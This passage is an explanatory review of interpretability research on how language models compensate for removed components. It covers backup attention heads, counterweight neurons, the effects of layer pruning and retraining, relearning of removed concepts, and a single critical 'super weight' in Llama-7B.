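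McGrath and colleagues gave this model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one whole layer of attention heads at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. In their examples, a later layer of heads then increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in that logit. The amount of compensation was related to the removed layer's usual direct effect on a prompt, which accounted for 92 per cent of the variation at the layer where the relationship was strongest.

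Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers, and tested the models on ordinary text like their training data. For each head, they focused on the 2 per cent of words where its direct effect was largest. They found incomplete and erratic self-repair in several families of models. A model could barely compensate for the loss of a head on one word, but overcompensate on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, they found no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the output when the head was removed.

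Part of this repair needs no response from any other component. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component changes, then

new logit = (old logit − direct effect) × (old size ÷ new size)

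Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5, and that removing the head shrinks the sum by about 2 per cent. Rescaling then brings the logit to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though the remaining components work as they did before. Rescaling also acts on the other words' logits, so it does much less to protect a narrow margin between two candidates. A 2 per cent change would add only about 0.05 to a margin of 2.57.

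Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough indication, because they used only the words where each head mattered most and limited the figure for each word to between 0 and 100 per cent. The clearest evidence comes from models in which only the rescaling follows the last layer's heads. Removing one of those heads still lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect, and sometimes raised the logit.

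The cause of the rest of self-repair is uncertain. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component by accident, in which case a model that tolerates the loss would learn better. Rushing and Nanda prefer the idea that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and many layers correct the errors that remain in it. On this view, a later head that can supply the name does so if no earlier head has. When they fed the backup heads the version of the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which supports the idea. But heads that do more basic jobs, such as recording which word came just before, do not seem to have substitutes, so the idea cannot apply to every part of a model.

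### Testing for a dormant backup

Researchers usually look for important components by removing them one at a time, or by calculating how the output would respond to a small change in each. Both methods can miss a backup. Gong and colleagues prove this with a simple model whose output is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *a*

Here *q* is 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is missing, and *a* is the activity of the backup, normally 1. While the main component is present, the output is 1 + 0 × *a* = 1, so removing or adjusting the backup changes nothing. A useless component with the same activity would give the same results in every test on the intact model. When the main component is missing, the output equals *a*, so removing the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing the useless component still changes nothing.

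Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore tests every head twice:

score = effect of removing the head once the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

A head whose removal has an effect of 0.50 in both tests scores 0, even though it is important. A head whose effect rises from 0.05 to 0.40 scores 0.35. Without the subtraction, the important head would rank above the backup.

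To measure an effect, the researchers look at the logits of all possible next words, so the method does not need to be told the right answer. If *v*ᵢ is the change in the logit of word *i*, *p*ᵢ is that word's probability in the intact model, and *v̄* is the average change weighted by those probabilities, then

effect = sum of *p*ᵢ × (*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²

This is the variance of the changes. It is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

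Gong and colleagues tested how well the scores distinguished the eight known backups from the rest of the 141 heads that were not name movers. They used ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best standard method for estimating each head's importance in the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers, without the subtraction, reached 0.758.

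A large disturbance alone does not reveal the backup heads. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal caused and in how far it shifted the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the ROC-AUC averaged 0.40, worse than guessing. Rescaling does not explain the result either, since holding it fixed raised the method's score to 0.983.

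Real backups are easier to find than the proof suggests. The proof assumes that a backup is completely dormant, but GPT-2's backup heads already contribute 0.57 to the margin in the intact model. It also covers only methods that examine each head by itself. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers reached 0.93 without removing any heads.

A high ROC-AUC also does not guarantee an accurate list when there are so few backups. The method's top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, and its top 20 included about six. Some of the extra heads may be real backups that the original list missed. To test this, the researchers removed the name movers and held selected heads at their normal outputs so they could not respond. Fixing the eight known backups reduced the margin by a further 0.57, compared with 0.90 for the method's top eight.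 Random sets of eight reduced it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

### Other model families and larger models

Only GPT-2 small has a documented list of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues tested the method differently on eight models from six other families, the largest with 8 billion weights. The task was to continue a random sequence that the model had already seen once. In each model, they removed the four main heads for this task and ten more that the method had chosen. Across the eight models, this did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing ten random heads.

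The advantage over other ways of choosing heads was less consistent. Removing the ten heads that ranked next for the same job did less damage than removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation in five of the models, and more in three. Averaged across the model families, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 6.70 times as much damage as removing random heads, compared with 6.86 times for one standard method that examines only the intact model. The tests show that conditional co-ablation finds heads that matter in many models, but not that it finds them better than simpler methods do.

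Bigger models may compensate less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same kind of two-name sentences to compare six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to take away 0.5 of the margin directly. In the smallest model, with 410 million weights, the rest of the network made up for the whole loss and raised the margin slightly. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was lost.

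The largest model still has backup heads. After a removal of about 0.85, its margin fell by 0.58, or by 0.88 when the researchers prevented the backup heads from responding. But the changes in all its remaining heads added up to only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the response in large models is spread over more heads, some of which work against each other, though they have not tested this. The largest model also suppresses the right name less before the removal, so there is less suppression to reduce. These results come from one narrow task, so they do not establish that large models are more fragile in general.

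### A substitute without relearning

The model's weights stayed fixed in all these experiments, and unlike a stroke patient or Plaut's damaged reading network, the model needed no practice. The backup heads respond because the residual stream they receive lacks the name movers' contribution. They finish responding within the forward pass in which the loss occurs, whereas even the finches that lost Nif took about two days to sing normally again.

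If the researchers restore the name movers, the backup heads return to their usual output on the next pass. The model does not improve with practice while the name movers are out, so it will do no better on a sentence that comes thousandth than if that same sentence had come first.

### Judging a part by removing it

Removing the name movers reduces GPT-2's margin by 11 per cent, though their direct effect accounts for nearly all of it. Both figures are correct, but the first is smaller because other components compensate for the loss. A small drop after removal, like a brain lesion that causes no deficit, does not show that the part was doing little. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a fully compensated part has a single "true" effect.

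They are less worried about researchers who only want to know which parts belong to a circuit. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so the main ones tend to stand out even when removal understates their importance. Borderline heads are easier to misjudge. The 26 heads in the original circuit study left out components that matter once certain others are gone. Wang and colleagues' first tests didn't reveal this, because the circuit and the full model behaved much alike when random subsets or whole groups of heads were removed from both. But when they searched for the subsets that would expose the largest difference, they found some whose removal left the two margins up to 3.09 apart, a large gap given that the full model's margin was 3.56 before any removal.

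Removing parts in combination would expose such gaps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Conditional co-ablation needs only 283 runs through the test sentences after the initial one, because the researcher has already chosen the main heads to remove. The method cannot identify those heads, so a wrong choice makes its results less accurate. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

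The same ambiguity affects developers who compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. Gupta and colleagues compressed ten of the name-retrieving heads in the smallest Pythia model this way, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 but the margin fell by only 0.54, so a test of the output would have missed most of the damage. With better settings, the share of the damage that reached the output was 55 per cent in the smallest model and 91 per cent in the largest. A developer who tested a compression method on the small model could therefore badly underestimate the damage it would do to the large one.

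## Whether language models compensate or only stop opposing

After Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2, the net effect of the heads not previously listed as backups changed from opposing the correct name to supporting it. These heads may have been compensating for the loss, or they may have been counteracting the name movers' signal all along and had less to counteract once it was gone.

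*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a paper from October 2026, argues for the second explanation and extends it to self-repair in general. It proposes that the components that seem to compensate, which it calls counterweights, were already opposing the signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal only ends that opposition.

### Changing one signal by degrees

Most studies of self-repair delete a component and compare the model before and after. Two measurements cannot show whether the other components respond gradually or switch on at some point, so the researchers changed the strength of one signal in steps.

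The researchers gave short factual statements to four models with 7 to 9 billion weights each (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) and asked whether each statement was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in its factual claim. For each model, they kept the pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. The margin was the average logit for the right verdict minus the average logit for the wrong one.

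The paper mostly studies single neurons, which are much smaller than attention heads. Each neuron in an MLP calculates one number, its activity, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. In Llama, one neuron was responsible for much of the separation between true and false statements, and in each of the other models two were. The paper calls these neurons the core.

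When the researchers gave the core the activity it had on the partner statement, the margin fell by 52.7 to 56.6 per cent, depending on the model. The paper concludes that the core accounts for about half of the total effect. But swapping the activity of the entire model would reverse the verdict, lowering the margin by 200 per cent. By that standard, the core accounts for just over a quarter of the effect.

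The researchers measured each change to a core neuron as a dose:

dose = (activity − midpoint) ÷ half the difference between the two activities

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4 and half the difference is 2. On the true statement, an activity of 6 is a dose of +1, as in the intact model. An activity of 4 is a dose of 0, where the neuron is still active but no longer distinguishes true from false. An activity of 2 is a dose of −1, which reverses the signal.

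Setting the activity to zero, a common way of deleting a neuron, gives a dose of −2 in this example. If the two activities had been 6 and 5, the same deletion would have given a dose of −11. Researchers who delete one neuron on many prompts therefore deliver many different doses without choosing them. This may partly explain why Rushing and Nanda found self-repair so erratic from one word to the next.

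### A gradual response or a switch

At each dose, the researchers measured what later components contributed to the margin. They swapped a component's activity for its activity on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. A negative contribution means that the margin rose, so the component had been opposing the right verdict. The paper proposes that the contribution *E* follows a straight line:

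*E* = own + gain × dose

A component's "own" is what it contributes when the core's signal is absent, and its "gain" is how strongly it responds to that signal. If own is 1 and gain is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 with the signal removed and 4 with the signal reversed. It goes from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, although neither own nor gain has changed. A component with negative gain is a counterweight, and one with positive gain is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

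A component that switches on only after the signal has gone would behave differently:

| Dose | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the counterweight | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Contribution of a component with a threshold at 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 4 |

An experiment that compared only the intact and reversed signals would find −2 and 4 for both components and miss the difference between them at the doses in between.

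One late neuron in Mistral, which promotes the word "false", nearly fits the straight line. Its own contribution is about −0.39 and its gain about −0.40, so the line predicts −0.79 in the intact model and 0.01 after a full reversal. The measured averages were −0.76 and 0.04. So reversing the core's signal ended this neuron's opposition to the right verdict but added almost no support for it.

### How well the line fits

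The researchers selected components for testing if their fixed lists of numbers would promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong" in any language. Of these, 81 came after the core and could respond to it. The gain was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81, comprising 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Among the other 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

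The paper says that the 68 components follow its law, but the researchers tested only whether the gain was zero, so the threshold component in the table would have passed too. The evidence for a straight line comes from a second test, in which they fitted each component's line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then took new measurements at +½ and −½. The median error at these new doses was 9 per cent of the component's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model.

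Those results are weaker evidence against a switch than they seem. A line fitted to the threshold component at +1, 0 and −1 would predict −1.5 and 1.5 at the half doses. The true values are −2 and 1, so each prediction would be off by 0.5, only 8 per cent of the component's range.

A more informative comparison, in the paper's appendix, uses a smooth curve through the same three doses. After weighting for precision, the curve predicted the new measurements with about a sixth of the line's squared error. For the threshold component, the curve would predict −2.75 and 0.25, which is worse than the line. The real components therefore seem to respond gradually, though not in an exactly straight line. The comparison pools all of them, so it could miss a few that switch on abruptly.

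The models' fixed weights partly predict which components will respond. The researchers measured how closely the list of numbers a core neuron adds matches the pattern each later component reads. Components with a closer match tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models, where 1 would mean an identical order. The match does not show whether a gain is positive or negative. It also predicts how much a component matters in the intact model about as well as it predicts the gain, so it may only identify influential components.

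The final rescaling of the residual stream explains little of the response, at most 4.5 per cent in one example neuron from each of three models. Rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it cannot turn opposition into support. Rushing and Nanda estimated about 30 per cent, but they removed heads, which usually shrinks the stream. The lower figure came from reversing a signal, which adds an opposite one and can enlarge the stream, so the two figures do not conflict.

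### Heads in the name-copying circuit

The researchers also tested the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences that contain two names. They varied the signal from two of the three name movers, using 300 pairs of sentences with the names exchanged. Of the ten later heads in the circuit that could respond, seven followed the line. All seven were counterweights, including several backup heads and the third name mover.

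One head had a gain of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next strongest. Researchers had already found that this head lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. When the name movers promote "Mary" less, the head has less to suppress.

Two of the three heads that did not fit are backup heads that hardly responded. The third also suppresses names, and its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. The researchers suspected it was receiving the name movers' signal partly through the dominant suppressor. When they controlled that suppressor along with the name movers, the third head's response became nearly linear and its gain almost quadrupled. This supports their explanation, although they looked for it only after the head had failed to fit.

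The word "counterweight" can mislead here, because a component with a negative gain can still favour the right answer. One component of an attention head in Mistral has a gain of −0.08. It contributes 0.22 in the intact model and 0.30, its own contribution, when the core's signal is removed, so it helps in both cases and helps more after the loss. GPT-2's backup heads, taken together, also favoured the right name before the name movers were removed. The phrase "stopping opposition" therefore describes the negative gain of these components rather than their effect on the answer.

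### What the experiments leave untested

The researchers chose components whose effect on words they could interpret, and many components have no such obvious link to the task. A component that switched on after damage but promoted no word for truth or falsehood would not have been tested. In Qwen alone, their scan marked 6,310 components with a suitable vocabulary, and they tested 22 of them. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about the models as a whole.

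The main experiment also covers only one task, with a one-word answer. The paper conjectures that recovery from other interventions, such as attempts to make a model forget something, may have the same cause, but it has no measurements to support this.

In the three models with two core neurons, the responding components restored only about 6 to 11 per cent of the margin that the researchers had erased. In Llama, the strongest counterweight rose from −0.10 to 0.25 over the range of doses, compared with a total margin of 7.78 across the two statements of a pair. The same components responded in versions of the models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so instruction training did not create the counterweights.

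Beyond a dose of −1, which is a full reversal, the responses level off, and the paper does not claim that the linear law holds there. Yet of the 53 components for which it compares the predicted and measured points where a contribution changes sign, 32 changed sign only beyond −1. The most striking cases, in which a strongly opposing component becomes a strongly supporting one, therefore lie mostly outside the range where the researchers established the law.

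Many ordinary deletions also give doses outside the range. Replacing one of GPT-2's name movers with its average output did so on 40 per cent of the sentence pairs, compared with 8 per cent for the other name mover. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the measured effect of changing a component includes a part that depends on the state of other components, and that this part grows with the size of the change. A law measured with moderate changes may not hold for the larger ones made in earlier studies.

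### Dormant backups and counterweights

The paper's account has more in common with the idea that backups switch on when needed than its presentation as a replacement suggests. A component with an own contribution of 3 and a gain of −3 contributes nothing in the intact model and 3 once the signal has gone. It would ordinarily be called a dormant backup, and it lies exactly on the straight line. In the simple model that Gong and colleagues use for their proof, the backup's contribution also rises in a straight line as the main component weakens.

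Removing two components together cannot show whether a model compensates or only stops opposing, either. Suppose the core adds 5 to the margin at full strength and nothing when its signal is gone, and the counterweight contributes 1 on its own and has a gain of −3, as before.

| State of the model | Core | Counterweight | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Without the core's signal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
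| Without the counterweight | 5 | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| Without both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The separate losses add up to zero, but the joint loss is 3. This excess arises even though nothing has switched on. GPT-2 showed the same kind of excess when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and backup heads together.

Conditional co-ablation would also miss this counterweight, because it measures the size of an effect but not its direction. Removing the counterweight changes the margin by 2 in the intact model and by only 1 without the core's signal, so its score would be negative, below that of a useless component. The method finds helpers that grow more important. Components found by searching for falling opposition may instead become less important, and a model can contain both kinds.

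The accounts disagree only about a component that does not respond until the signal has fallen by a large amount. The paper accepts that such a component would be a true switch and would refute its conjecture in that setting, and that its experiments do not rule one out. The available evidence from GPT-2 favours a gradual response, since the combined output of eight backup heads grew steadily as Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers. The combined output does not show how each head behaves.

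No published reply to the paper had appeared by early December 2026. Gupta and colleagues came closest to an independent test. They measured how much repair came from heads that suppress the predicted word and how much from everything else. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, they removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the model restored 0.97 of the margin that the removal had directly taken away. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, other components 0.51, and rescaling most of the remainder.

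The proportions varied widely between models. In the smallest Pythia model, a removal of about 0.80 reduced the suppressors' opposition by 0.58, while other heads added 0.17. In the model with 1 billion weights, a removal of the same size made the suppressors slightly stronger, and other heads added 1.11. Gupta and colleagues identified suppressors by their weights, so some of the "other" heads could be suppressors that their test misses. Still, reduced opposition from known suppressors clearly does not account for all self-repair.

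They also found that suppressors and backup heads respond to different signals. They hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads but let the rest of the model receive it. The suppressors' effect weakened, as it does after a full removal, but the backup heads hardly responded or contributed slightly less than usual. Backup heads therefore seem to react to wider changes in the model rather than to the missing signal. The straight-line law allows a signal to arrive indirectly, but measuring how well two components' weights match would not reveal that route.

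### Why a model would oppose its own answer

It would be strange for training to produce suppression that only weakens a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression corrects a preference that grew too strong in earlier layers. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rises above its final value partway through the layers and then falls. In the two largest, it is highest at the end. Suppression is also only about 5 per cent of the margin in the largest model, compared with 25 per cent in the smallest.

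The excess and the suppression tended to rise and fall together during training, but the researchers did not alter either one to see whether the other changed too. The excess disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other words instead of with the wrong name.

Components often oppose each other even in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. This measure is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled what the previous one had added. The correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution, much as the counterweight law would predict.

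This pattern developed during training. In one model it was absent after 5 per cent of the training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds several possible features of a text and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. But they found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model in which researchers first described backup heads, so self-repair does not depend on this pattern.

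## Language models that lose layers, concepts or a single weight

Three name movers are a small fraction of GPT-2's 144 attention heads. Developers often remove much more of a model, which they call pruning, because a smaller model needs less memory and runs faster. Deleting a quarter of the layers makes a model about 1.3 times as fast, according to *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026). Developers usually train the pruned model a little more, which is called fine-tuning. The surviving parts can then compensate gradually as their weights change, as well as immediately, as backup heads do.

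### Deleting whole layers

Deleting a layer removes its contribution to the residual stream. It also changes what the later layers add, because they read the stream without that contribution. The damage should be smallest when the deleted layer had changed the stream very little.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights, and swapped neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy at predicting the next word. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, probably because it helps convert words into the form that the other layers use.

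Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed long blocks of layers from models with up to 70 billion weights. To choose a block, they compared the stream entering it with the stream leaving it:

distance = angle between the two lists of numbers ÷ 180°

A distance of 0 means the block leaves the direction of the stream unchanged, and 0.5 means the directions before and after the block are unrelated. The researchers removed the block with the smallest distance, connected the layers on either side, and fine-tuned the model on 164 or 328 million tokens (words and word fragments) of web text. They tested it mainly on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. Scores changed little as the researchers removed more layers, then dropped abruptly to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

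| Model | Share of layers removed when MMLU fell to guessing |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Fine-tuning postponed this drop only slightly. It helped more with predicting ordinary text, where the error after fine-tuning grew slowly and steadily with each layer removed. But Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as soon as the researchers removed any layers.

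*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It reports that layers in the second half of a model depend little on one another's results, though nearly all of them affect the current word. If so, deleting one would remove its contribution without disrupting the rest.

The best layers to remove from a model also depend on the repair that follows. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* reports that deleting one continuous block of layers is close to the worst choice without repair but close to the best with it.

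### Choosing an answer and writing one

In many multiple-choice tests, researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. To write an answer, the model has to rank the right token above every other token in its vocabulary at each step until the answer is complete.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pruned model could choose and write the right answers to the same factual questions in nine languages. They set half the weights in the pruned parts of Qwen3-8B to zero, without deleting layers. Among questions that the intact model had got right in both formats, the pruned model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 12 per cent of those in English, 39 per cent of those in Swahili and 50 per cent of those in Bengali.

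The first token of the correct answer still had a median rank of 3.5, but the model wrote only the top-ranked token. On a fixed set of questions, its accuracy fell from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent. When the researchers sampled ten varied answers to each question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent, though a user would still have to know which answer was right. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the loss in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 percentage points, so the model still had much of the ability.

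Some of the failures may only be differences in wording. When asked for the date the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which is less precise but consistent with the first answer. Ten attempts recovered only 12 per cent of the failed answers in Bengali and Telugu, so more of the knowledge may have been lost in those languages.

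*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that pruned models made errors in basic arithmetic. One model multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192, then multiplied 364 by 7 and got 2,448 instead of 2,548. A lower ranking does not explain these arithmetic errors. Pruned models also made errors in computer code, such as closing a square bracket with a round one.

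The researchers tested whether long answers were causing the trouble by setting problems with one-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered its accuracy. Three models averaged 29 per cent accuracy after losing a quarter of their layers, so pruning had damaged the calculation itself.

### Long chains of reasoning

Length can still make the damage worse. Suppose each step of a solution has a chance *e* of an error that the model never corrects. The chance of completing *n* steps without such an error is

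(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each step, *e*, is 1 in 1,000, the model completes 90 per cent of 100-step solutions and 37 per cent of 1,000-step solutions. If pruning doubles *e*, a test that takes only a few steps would barely show the change, but the completion rates for these longer solutions would fall to 82 and 14 per cent.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, studied two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. As they deleted layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, was near zero once a tenth of the layers were deleted. In tests with different limits on reasoning length, Qwen3-8B still performed fairly well after losing one layer, but its performance collapsed after it lost two or three. Losing one layer badly impaired the other model, s1.1-7B.

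The pruned models often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. With one common method of choosing layers, removing one layer raised the share of looping answers from Qwen3-8B from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, and removing two raised it to 100 per cent. Penalising repeated words lowered accuracy. Drawing up to 32 answers did not close the gap with the unpruned model either, whereas drawing ten did in Wen's experiment.

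The length of the answer is not always the deciding factor. Gromov's pruned Llama-2-70B kept its MMLU score fairly well even when it wrote out its reasoning first. But *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B did much worse on MMLU after losing middle or deep layers if they had to write their answers. The difference could come from the size of the models or from the tests, so neither result establishes how much long answers contribute to the drop in scores.

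A pruned model can also get the right answer but need longer reasoning to reach it. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a model that lost only 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K, but whose average reasoning length grew from 386 to 799 tokens. On the harder AIME problems it lost 14.0 points, and more of its answers ran into the length limit. Ian Waterman similarly does some everyday tasks well, but they take extra concentration that an observer might not notice. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that some pruned models reach the correct answer but keep looping and never give it as their final answer.

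### What retraining restores

Shrestha and colleagues first tried to repair their models with a modest amount of general training. They trained them on the intact model's answers, which worked better than answers from a public collection. Llama-3.1-8B, with a quarter of its layers removed, regained about 90 per cent of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on tests that required writing.

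They then tested the pruned models under more favourable conditions. Each intact model wrote eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, and its pruned version trained on nearly 54,000 of these solutions. All the pruned model's weights could change during this training.

| Model | GSM8K score, intact | Score after pruning | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
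| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Llama regained about 65 per cent of what it had lost, and Qwen about 72 per cent. Mistral-7B did much worse, reaching 11.3 per cent compared with 46.1 per cent when intact.

More training may not close the gap. Minitron, a publicly released model, lost half its layers and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After further fine-tuning by Shrestha and colleagues, it scored 23.9 per cent on GSM8K, about half the intact model's score, and still had trouble with simple arithmetic. However, Minitron's developers reported better results after training stages that the released version had not gone through, and Shrestha and colleagues do not conclude that full recovery is impossible.

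Retraining can remove the visible sign of a deficit without repairing it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on up to 10,000 worked solutions, and looping almost disappeared. Before fine-tuning, the pruned s1.1-7B found the right prime number, 17, on one AIME problem, then repeated a sentence about it endlessly. After fine-tuning, it wrote a fluent solution that used 11 instead and answered 5, when the correct answer was 110.

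Wang and colleagues also had another language model count how often three habits appeared in s1.1-7B's reasoning. After fine-tuning, the pruned versions again checked results and went back to correct steps about as often as the intact model, but all six still divided problems into smaller goals less often. Someone who looked only at how often the model checked its work could easily think it had recovered.

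The retraining method matters. In ordinary distillation, a pruned model learns to imitate the intact one, often on existing text. *ShortOPD* (2026) trains the pruned model on text it generates itself, so it can learn from the mistakes it tends to make. This gained 6.4 to 9.0 points over ordinary distillation on writing tests, but only 0.9 to 2.1 points on multiple choice, so comparing the two methods on multiple choice alone would understate the benefit.

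### Relearning a removed concept

In these experiments, developers tried to remove the parts that mattered least. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) instead tried to remove the neurons that mattered most to one concept, place names. They trained DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, to label names in news text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero.

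They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the names that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

After the removal, precision was 0.019 and recall 0.147, so the F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915, and eight raised it to 0.928.

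The concept seemed to return in a different part of the model. Before the removal, the last layer held 22 per cent of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, the largest share of any layer. After retraining it held 9 per cent, and an earlier layer held the largest share, 20 per cent. By contrast, the corrupted language model in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* re-formed its original components.

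Some neurons took on place names in addition to related meanings they already had. One responded strongly to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" in the original model, and after retraining it still did but also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". To test this more widely, Lo and colleagues compared the meanings of the five words that activated each neuron most strongly before and after retraining. In DistilBERT, the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names after retraining had tended to respond to words with similar meanings before it.

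This is weak evidence that related neurons make better substitutes, because a neuron whose meaning hardly changed would also get a high similarity score. In a second model, DistilGPT2, most neurons scored highly whether or not they had become associated with place names. Lo and colleagues also warn against drawing a firm link.

The speed of recovery is also hard to interpret because retraining used labelled examples of the same task, so the model may have learned much of it afresh. DistilGPT2 ended with an F1 score of 0.507, compared with 0.434 before the damage, so the extra training did more than restore what was lost. Training an equally damaged model that had never learned the task would show how much the earlier learning helped.

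Removing a random half of DistilGPT2's neurons also did more harm than removing the half most associated with place names. The random removal lowered its score from 0.443 to 0.219, and the targeted one from 0.434 to 0.385. So in that model, the neurons most associated with place names were not the ones the task depended on most. Even so, the results suggest that when developers delete neurons to make a model forget something dangerous, further training on related material may bring it back.

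### A single indispensable weight

DistilBERT recovered almost completely after losing half its neurons, but some much larger models fail when they lose one weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such a weight, one of about 7 billion in Llama-7B. They measured the damage partly by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step.

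| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other very large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |

The super weight is in an MLP in an early layer, where it multiplies the activity of one extremely active neuron. If the activity were 100 times the usual size and the weight 10 times, their product would be 1,000 times the usual size, far larger than what the other neurons add.

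The result is a huge number at one position in the stream, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation. Later layers add to the stream without replacing it, so the super activation persists through the model. It has the same size and position whatever the prompt. Setting the super weight to zero shrinks the super activation by 75 per cent.

Without the super weight, the model favours common words and punctuation that carry little meaning. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent. The damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0 per cent.

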